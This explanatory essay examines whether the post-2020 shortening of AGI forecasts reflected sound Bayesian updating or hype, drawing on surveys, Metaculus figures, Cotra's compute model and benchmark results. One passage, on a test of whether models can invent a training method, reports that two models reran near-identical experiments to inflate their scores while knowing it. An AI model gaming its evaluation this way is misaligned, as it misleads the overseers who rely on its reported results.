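# Was the shortening of AGI timelines after 2020 rational updating or a hype cycle?

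## How far did AGI forecasts move after 2020, and what could explain it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have predicted when it will arrive since the field began in the 1950s. Between 2020 and 2026, many forecasters moved their dates closer, some by decades, and people disagree about why. Some think forecasters corrected their estimates because AI systems improved faster than they had expected. Others think publicity, vivid demonstrations and commercial excitement influenced them.

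A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. A good timeline gives probabilities for several dates, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2080, rather than a single year. People usually quote the median date, which is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. Someone with a median date of 2045 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2045.

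A prior is the probability a forecaster assigns before seeing a piece of evidence. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match results. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration requires many predictions with known outcomes, but AGI is a single event that has not happened yet, so nobody can score AGI timelines directly.

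### Who forecasts, and what they forecast

The longest comparable series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They estimate when this will be feasible, not when businesses will adopt it. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. Some respondents are instead asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the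 Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 people, 15% of those who received the invitation.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) provides a useful earlier baseline. It reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that put a similar question to four groups of specialists, but with the lower bar of a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In July 2025, replying to the forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

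The second source is Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and the site combines them. It has two AGI questions, which people often confuse. Anthony opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), on 18 January 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) says it requires a single system to pass a Turing test (a judge in conversation takes it for a human), score at least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT, do well on a set of language puzzles and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020. It adds expert knowledge in many fields, robotic skill and a two-hour Turing test with a judge who is trying to expose the machine. The Decoder's news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by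 2026* (2023) reports the forecasts on both questions in 2022 and 2023. Wiblin's podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) gives the forecast on the harder question at the start of 2026.

The third source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly collects forecasts from the same scientists, economists, industry figures and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey wave from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the probability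 that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Then, assuming this happens, they forecast the date.

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Milestone | Median date | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 AI specialists | Most professions, typical human level | 2040 | about 27 | Müller and Bostrom |
| 2016 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 | 45 | Grace and colleagues |
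| 2022 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 | 38 | Grace and colleagues |
| Oct 2023 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 | 24 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Full automation of labor | 2164 | 142 | Grace and colleagues |
| Oct 2023 | AI researchers | Full automation of labor | 2116 | 93 | Grace and colleagues |
| Early 2020 | Metaculus users | Easier AGI question | 2050 | 30 | The Decoder |
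| Feb 2021 | Metaculus users | Easier AGI question | 2036 | 15 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 2022 | Metaculus users | Easier AGI question | Oct 2042 | 20 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | Metaculus users | Easier AGI question | Jan 2026 | 3 | The Decoder |
| Oct 2025 | Metaculus users | Easier AGI question | Oct 2027 | 2 | Anthony |
| Second half of 2026 | Metaculus users | Easier AGI question | Sept 2027 | 1 | Metaculus |
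| 2022 | Metaculus users | Harder AGI question | mid-2057 | 35 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | Metaculus users | Harder AGI question | Oct 2031 | 8 | The Decoder |
| Feb 2025 | Metaculus users | Harder AGI question | Apr 2030 | 5 | Metaculus |
| Jan 2026 | Metaculus users | Harder AGI question | Nov 2033 | 8 | Wiblin |
| Second half of 2026 | Metaculus users | Harder AGI question | Nov 2030 | 4 | Metaculus |
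| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP experts | LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | 21 | Forecasting Research Institute |

### Did Metaculus stand fifty years out in 2020?

None of the Metaculus readings above reaches fifty years, although according to a much-repeated summary, forecasters there put AGI fifty years away in 2020 and five years away by the middle of the decade. Sarma and colleagues repeat this summary and apply it to both questions. Language models drafted most of that report's text, and its human researchers then checked it. In early 2020 only the easier question existed, and its median, based on about twenty people's forecasts, was 2050, or thirty years away. A year later the median was 2036, or fifteen years away. The highest reading for the harder question,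 in 2022, was mid-2057, or thirty-five years away.

The fifty may be a mean rather than a median. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Metaculus community in February 2021 gave a 10% chance that even the easier milestone would take more than a century, and a tail that long pulls the mean far past the median. In the 2012–13 poll, the median date was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The same blog post says forecasters expected AGI in "the 2035 - 2040 range". That range loosely summarizes the easier question's 2036 forecast and a separate question about whether a machine could pass for a human scientist by 2040, so it has no bearing on the harder question.

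The Decoder summarizes the 2023 figures as a shift of about 25 years within a year on both questions. That is right for the harder question. On the easier one, the forecast had moved about 25 years since early 2020, and a little under 17 in the final year.

### When the dates moved, and in which direction

Most of the shortening happened in a short period. From 2016 to 2022, the researchers' HLMI date moved by one year, roughly what we would expect if nothing had surprised them. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it moved by thirteen years. The forecast for the harder Metaculus question moved about 26 years earlier over much the same period. Since then it has fluctuated between 2030 and 2033, and it is now only a year earlier than in 2023. The forecast for the easier question has moved later since 2023, and January 2026 passed without that question resolving.

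Forecasts moved in both directions. The easier question's median slipped from 2036 to 2042 between early 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. The harder question's median moved later by more than three and a half years between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier by three years. Wiblin attributes the 2025 delay mainly to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their gains in mathematics and coding had not spread to messier work, and much of the improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time, which is expensive to extend. By July 2026, Wiblin was explaining the swing back in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Coding agents had become good enough to take on long projects, and longer thinking time had turned out to account for less of the improvement than people believed. In FutureSearch's *How long until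 AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), several individual forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone in the sample who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

Some of the shift could be an artefact of who answered and how the question was run. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that an aggregate can move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody changes their mind. The easier Metaculus question grew from about twenty forecasters to 747 by 2023 and 1,800 by 2026. The 2023 researcher survey drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022, though Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

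The wording of the questions strongly affects the forecasts. In 2023 the researchers forecast full automation of labor 69 years later than HLMI, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Those asked to name a year for a fixed probability put HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those asked to name a probability for a fixed year. But the wording barely changed between rounds, and even 34 years is shorter than the combined forecast of 2022. The change between rounds therefore looks real, even if the dates themselves are unreliable.

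In the 2023 survey, the forecast for the main milestone moved thirteen years earlier, but oddly, the dates for the steps towards it barely changed. Respondents also dated 32 specific tasks that had appeared in the 2022 round. On average those dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. One possible explanation is that the excitement of 2023 affected answers to the vague question about the main milestone but not to the specific ones. A more charitable explanation is that researchers changed their minds about what comes after those tasks, most of which they already expected within a decade. The survey cannot distinguish between the two.

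### The range of views in 2026

Forecasters at the end of 2026 remain far apart. Metaculus users are at the early end, with a 50% probability that the harder question resolves between March 2028 and October 2036. The AI Futures Project, which models AI progress in detail, reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier. Researchers such as Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are at the late end. Their 2025 appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast was titled "AGI is still 30 years away".

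The LEAP medians of 2050 and 2047 are nearer to that end, and they understate the wait. The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The experts therefore in effect give AGI a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057. This calculation crudely treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, but the corrected date is certainly later than 2050.

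The gap between Metaculus and LEAP is partly due to their definitions. A Metaculus question requires only one successful system, while LEAP requires a product on sale at a bounded cost and a majority of panelists who agree about it. The gap probably also reflects who was surveyed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of a group that Epoch AI loosely describes as junior AI professionals expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the broad researcher survey's date for a milestone of the same name. Müller and Bostrom write that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. The researchers' date in 2023 and the LEAP experts' date in 2026 were both 24 years away, but that may be coincidence, since the 2016 and 2022 surveys don't fit the pattern.

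### Two hypotheses

The updating hypothesis is that forecasters shortened their timelines because they saw evidence that was more likely if AGI is near than if it is far, and by about as much as that evidence warranted. The hype hypothesis is that attention, vivid demonstrations, incentives and commercial excitement moved them, and would have done so even if the evidence had been much weaker. Both can be partly true. Good evidence could have started the shift and excitement carried it too far, or one group could have updated soundly while another followed the crowd. The two hypotheses still lead to different predictions in four areas.

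Resolved forecasts, whose outcomes are now known, are the most direct evidence. If the updating hypothesis is right, forecasts made before the shift about nearer-term results, such as test scores and performance on particular tasks, should mostly have underestimated the pace of progress, and those made after it should err about equally in both directions. If hype caused the shift, the later forecasts should mostly overestimate the pace.

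The pattern of revisions over time may also help distinguish rational updating from hype. A rational forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Excitement tends to build on itself and then collapse, which would produce a long run of revisions in one direction followed by a reversal. A reversal alone is weak evidence of hype, because new evidence can also move a rational forecast in either direction.

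The timing of revisions matters too. Forecasters who follow evidence should revise their forecasts after technical results, including those that got little coverage, but not after a surge in coverage without new results. ChatGPT is a poor test because it was both a technical advance and a publicity event. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a better one. Wiblin describes it as exactly on the existing trend in capability and a flop in the public imagination, so a forecaster who was tracking capability had little reason to revise after its release.

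Finally, the two hypotheses differ on whose forecasts should move most. Under the updating hypothesis, it should be the people whose priors fitted the new evidence worst. Under the hype hypothesis, it should be those with the most exposure to publicity and the least knowledge to weigh it with, or those with something to gain. LEAP offers a first hint, because it asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The public moved least, despite starting lowest, whereas it should have moved most if publicity simply swayed the least informed. But the question concerns impact rather than the date of AGI, and members of the public may just have paid less attention to AI news than the panel's specialists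 did.

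## How much should surprising AI results change a forecast?

How much a surprising AI result should change a forecast depends on how plausible the competing hypotheses were beforehand and how likely each one made the result. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising beliefs, combines the two.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are its probability divided by its rival's, so 20% against 80% makes odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. For hypotheses S and B and a piece of evidence E:

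P(S given E) / P(B given E) = [P(S) / P(B)] × [P(E given S) / P(E given B)]

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If a result had a 60% chance of happening under S and a 20% chance under B, the ratio is 3, and seeing the result triples the odds on S. An impressive result that was equally likely under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

### A worked example

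Let S be the hypothesis that scaling existing methods (training larger models on more data with more computation) is enough to reach AGI. Let B be the hypothesis that AGI needs breakthroughs nobody has made yet. Suppose that, counting from 2020, the median wait is 15 years under S and 60 years under B, and that each hypothesis gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year. That chance is about 4.5% a year under S and 1.1% under B. For a forecaster who puts probability p on S, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years is:

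p × 2^(−t/15) + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/60)

The median date is the year when the probability that AGI has not yet arrived falls to one half. With 20% probability on S, that takes about 45 years, so the median is 2065. Now suppose three surprising results arrive, with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 2.

| Evidence counted | Odds, S to B | Probability of S | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% | 2065 |
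| One surprise (ratio 3) | 3 to 4 | 43% | 2051 |
| Two surprises (3 × 2) | 3 to 2 | 60% | 2044 |
| Three surprises (3 × 2 × 2) | 3 to 1 | 75% | 2040 |
| Three overlapping surprises (joint ratio 4) | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2048 |

Three fairly modest surprises bring the median 25 years closer, so a shift of decades can be rational. S and B imply such different waits that moving probability from one to the other moves the median a long way.

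The starting point matters just as much. A forecaster who gave S only a 2% probability in 2020 would have had a median of about 2078. The same three surprises would raise that probability to 20% and bring the median to 2065, where the other forecaster began. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their medians would still be 25 years apart.

The table also simplifies by measuring every wait from 2020, as if the surprises had all come at once. A forecast made at the start of 2026 has to include six years without AGI, which is mild evidence against S. The median is then about 2047 with the surprises and 2073 without them. Both dates are later than in the table, but the surprises still move the median about 26 years earlier.

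### When surprises overlap

A forecaster should multiply the ratios together only if the surprises are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that one surprise doesn't make another more or less likely. AI results rarely meet that condition. One larger training run can raise a model's scores in law, mathematics and programming at once. After the first high score, the others are no longer very surprising under either hypothesis, so their ratios should be close to 1. In the table's last row, the second and third surprises together contribute a factor of only about 1.3. A forecaster who treats the surprises as independent gets 2040 when the answer should be 2048.

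A real case came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the gain. Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) announced that everyone at the AI Futures Project who had made a forecast now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Other forecasters soon followed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström,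 2026) described an interview with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as adding to a revision already under way.

Anyone who read all of these and treated each as a separate reason to expect AGI sooner would be counting much of the same evidence several times. The revisions carry some information, since each forecaster brought their own knowledge to the report, but someone who has already read it should change their forecast only a little more in response to them. The report also overlaps with older evidence. One of its measures of pace is an index built from benchmark scores, so a forecaster who had already updated on those scores has already counted part of the report's evidence. Outsiders also have to take a good deal on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material was open to more than one interpretation.

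### Forecasters who published their reasoning

Alex Irpan, a researcher in robot learning, published a forecast in August 2020 and revised it in 2024. Irpan defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (at least 95%) economically valuable work, and weighed two hypotheses very like S and B. By 2020, successes from larger models had already persuaded Irpan to take scaling seriously. Irpan was then surprised by how much a model could do when its basic training consisted only of predicting the next word. In 2020 Irpan had also expected that getting such a model to act on a user's intent would be very hard. Some extra training on examples of instructions was enough, and a model with this training outperformed one without it that was more than a hundred times larger. Irpan had also thought it unlikely that a popular AI product would pay for its own improvement, a scenario that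 became more plausible when ChatGPT came out.

Irpan raised the probability of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25%, which triples the odds, and moved the 10% date from 2035 to 2028. Irpan kept the median at 2045 and the 90% date at 2070, reasoning that AGI would still take a long time if scaling stopped working. That is a good reason to keep the 90% date but a weaker one to keep the median, because in a model like the worked example, any extra weight on scaling brings every date closer.

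In an influential 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra forecast transformative AI by estimating how much computation the human brain uses and when a training run on a comparable scale would become affordable. Cotra first pictured transformative AI as a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can. Two years later, Cotra's median had moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) also raised the probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35% and calculated the implied likelihood ratio as (0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85), or about 3.

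Little of the change in Cotra's forecast came from news. The most important reason was a new view of what AI would need to do. A system that automated most machine learning research might be enough, even if it could not yet do every remote job, because it might speed up everything else. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. The continued success of scaling moved the forecast only slightly, because the 2020 model already included an 80% chance that scaled-up versions of existing methods would work. Progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted, and Cotra counted this in favour of shorter timelines but was unsure how much weight to give it. Publicity does not explain most of these changes well. But corrections to an old model are not surprises in the Bayesian sense either, and they show that the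 2020 forecast was less solid than its detail suggested.

Irpan and Cotra each roughly tripled their odds of AGI or transformative AI by the mid-2030s. They relied on much of the same evidence (larger language models kept improving), so someone who trusts them both should not multiply the odds by nine.

The absence of a surprising result is also evidence. At the start of 2025, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought very fast progress that year was quite plausible, and gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. Progress was only somewhat faster than the earlier trend. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered that figure to about 15%, which roughly halves the odds. The probability for 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because steady progress also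 made it less likely that AI was about to plateau.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position more abruptly. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040. In early 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He attached no probabilities to his 2026 forecasts, so we can't calculate the likelihood ratio, but his expected wait for superintelligence shrank by several years within months.

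The main surprise was mathematics. Patel writes that in 2024 models could barely solve high school competition problems, and that in 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel took this as support for a particular version of S, in which skill at well-defined, checkable problems is enough to automate AI research, and automated research then supplies whatever else is missing. The argument assumes that AI research resembles mathematics. Progress in AI has mostly come from trying many combinations of known ideas and keeping whatever makes training work better, which draws on the same persistence and wide reading that current models bring to mathematics. If the resemblance is weak, the mathematical results are much less informative about AGI.

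### Do benchmark scores tell the hypotheses apart?

All of this depends on likelihood ratios of 2 or 3, and a critic can reply that the ratios for most AI results are much closer to 1. Test scores would rise if AGI were near, but they would also rise if AI were going to be a useful tool and AGI were far off, so higher scores are weak evidence for either view.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that surprising benchmark results can be weak evidence. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, they argue, but people often take them to measure progress in applications. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows remarkably little about whether it can practise law, because the exam overemphasizes subject knowledge and underemphasizes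 practical skills that are hard to test on a computer. Narayanan adds in a slide deck that models are often unreliable even at tasks they are capable of doing, and that a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions all day.

In the worked example, suppose each of the three surprises has a ratio of only 1.2. Then the probability of S rises from 20% to 30%, and the median moves from 2065 to 2058. Someone who moved the median to 2040 on that evidence would have overreacted to impressive demonstrations.

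Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about AI's effects on society rather than when AGI will arrive. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses the long causal chain between better AI and those effects. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that AI will spread slowly. But AGI could arrive soon even if AI spreads slowly. Slow adoption matters under LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires a product on sale, but hardly matters under a definition based on capability alone.

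Narayanan updated the objection in a September 2026 note on an Anthropic chart, which showed its model Claude leading a fast-growing share of the company's research tasks. Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and further still from faster progress or an intelligence explosion. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

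*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models can do the inventive part of research. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then gave two models that had never seen the paper on this technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on AI chips, with no internet access. The models had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing baseline.

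Neither Sol nor Fable came close to matching the human method. Sol's method appeared to copy earlier ones and slowed training. After correcting for the extra time, Owen and Bye credited it with 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's method did not help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get better results by chance, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the scores. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short, as did Fable 5 when given the paper's text. Having a good idea and carrying it out were therefore both bottlenecks.

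This is better evidence than an exam score, because it tests an ability that B implies existing methods lack. But it covers only one technique, and a model from 2026 would probably have failed the test even if S is true and AGI is 15 years away. So the result barely changes the odds between S and B, and counts mainly against forecasts that AI will automate its own research within months. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast.

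### What the results of 2026 add

Open mathematical problems avoid the worst faults of benchmarks. A model cannot memorise an answer that nobody has found, and experts' failed attempts show how hard the problem is. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. Patel also points to hundreds of important results on questions that had occupied leading mathematicians and computer scientists for decades. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory in the same week.

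These results were much more likely if existing methods can produce discoveries than if discovery has to wait for a conceptual breakthrough in AI. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why language models knew so much and had discovered nothing. A likelihood ratio of 3, perhaps more, seems reasonable for the whole group. The hundreds of theorems are not hundreds of independent surprises, because they all result from how well reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works when a computer can check the answer.

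Long stretches of independent work are also harder to explain away than exam scores. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes models completing very large software projects whose results are easy to check. Its forecast for progress in 2026 changed from slightly slower than in 2025 to decidedly faster. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did so poorly at inventing a training method, carried out the final training of a smaller model largely by itself from a fairly vague prompt. Following an established method is evidently much easier for these models than devising a new one, but their ability to do so still counts against the idea that they are good only at exams.

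The objection still holds for work that needs judgment and is hard to check. METR tested some work of this kind in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially on some tasks, but that when the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on Epoch AI's everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics.

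Benchmarks also still exaggerate what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI saw and 41 times what Google saw. Naam finds that the gap is growing, in which case adding a fixed delay to a forecast can't correct for it. If the gap were constant at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmark by less than two years at METR's earlier rate of one doubling every four months.

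The mathematical results strongly support a narrow version of S, in which existing methods are enough for problems with checkable answers. They support the broad version, in which the same methods are enough for nearly all cognitive work, only to the extent that the skill transfers or AI research can supply the rest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that models are less productive at work because they lack some learning abilities, and that a system like GPT-6 cannot automate all white-collar jobs. Patel's case for 2030 therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI research is unusually easy to check. Epoch AI's test counts against that claim, because inventing a training method is a fairly well-defined problem with a measurable result, and the models failed at it.

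Well-informed people still interpret this evidence somewhat differently. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Their odds differ by at least a factor of four, which different priors could easily produce. Owen and Bye plan to expand their test and run it again. If a model invented a training method as good as one it had never seen, that would be much stronger evidence for the broad version of S than another high exam score or another theorem.

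## Were forecasts before 2020 too long, and did memories of AI winters make them so?

If the AGI dates that forecasters gave in 2020 were too late, part of the later shortening was an overdue correction. Nobody can check those dates yet, but a few forecasters published their assumptions, and we can now compare some of those assumptions with measurements.

A common explanation for late AGI dates is that researchers remembered the AI winters, periods in the 1970s and from the late 1980s when funding and confidence collapsed after early promises failed. Psychologists have found two mental habits that would make such memories last.

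### Anchoring and conservatism

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to the first number a person considered. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and asking whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel. The volunteers then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the answer.

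Conservatism, in this technical sense, means revising a belief in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. Ward Edwards studied it in the 1960s with two bags of poker chips. One held 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other held the reverse. The experimenter chose a bag at random and drew twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Suppose eight were red and four were blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the four extra reds raise the odds from even to about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Most people said between 70% and 80%, about what one or two extra reds would justify.

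Edwards could calculate the right answer, but nobody knows the right likelihood ratios for AGI, so slow revision could be a bias or sound caution. The researchers' HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, which fits either explanation. Cotra's 2020 report, Biological Anchors, is a better test case because it gives a number for every assumption.

### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra defined a transformative model as one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI describes Cotra's method step by step.

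The first step is to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra used the human brain as a reference point in several ways, called these comparisons anchors, and gave each a weight. (The term has nothing to do with anchoring bias.) Computation is measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Central estimate, in operations | Weight |
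|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-scale network whose tasks take seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-scale network whose tasks take minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-scale network whose tasks take weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
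| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. If the test is a two-week project, each round of learning takes a lot of computation. Cotra regarded the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty.

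The second step is to estimate how soon a training run could meet the requirement. Cotra projected three trends and multiplied them. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The product of these trends is the growth in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

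The last step compares the two sides for each year. The model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

A simplified version shows what drives the date. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. The middle of Cotra's range is around 3 × 10^34, or 300 billion times more. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, the wait in years is:

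log(300 billion) / log(g)

Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to a factor of about 2.5 a year, which gives a wait of 29 years and a date of 2049. The full model uses ranges and limits that this formula ignores, but the results are close.

### Which input failed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten checked the inputs using figures from a 2025 analysis by John Crox. Crox had compared Epoch AI's data with the assumptions made by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model built on Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by about 10.7. (Their figure is higher than 2.5, probably because Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast before 2025.) The amount of computation developers had grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, which matches the expected figure only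 by coincidence, and better algorithms made each unit of it 3.0 times more useful each year.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, but Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was 200%. That error accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth the forecast missed, measured in doublings. Much of the rest came from longer training runs, which Cotra left out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training computation has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, which makes the hardware error somewhat larger.

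Davidson's model had given a median of 2043. When Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers, the date moved to about 2030. Only about half of that change came from faster growth. The rest came from a lower estimate of the computation that full automation would require. That estimate was based on a guess, far more open to dispute than the growth data, that AI systems in 2024 could already automate a few percent of AI research.

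The growth data also have problems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for progress in algorithms and data combined, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. Much of the gain may come from better training data, and some may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a few changes, such as the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. If so, progress in algorithms would slow whenever growth in computation slowed, and multiplying the two rates would overstate how long the combined pace can last.

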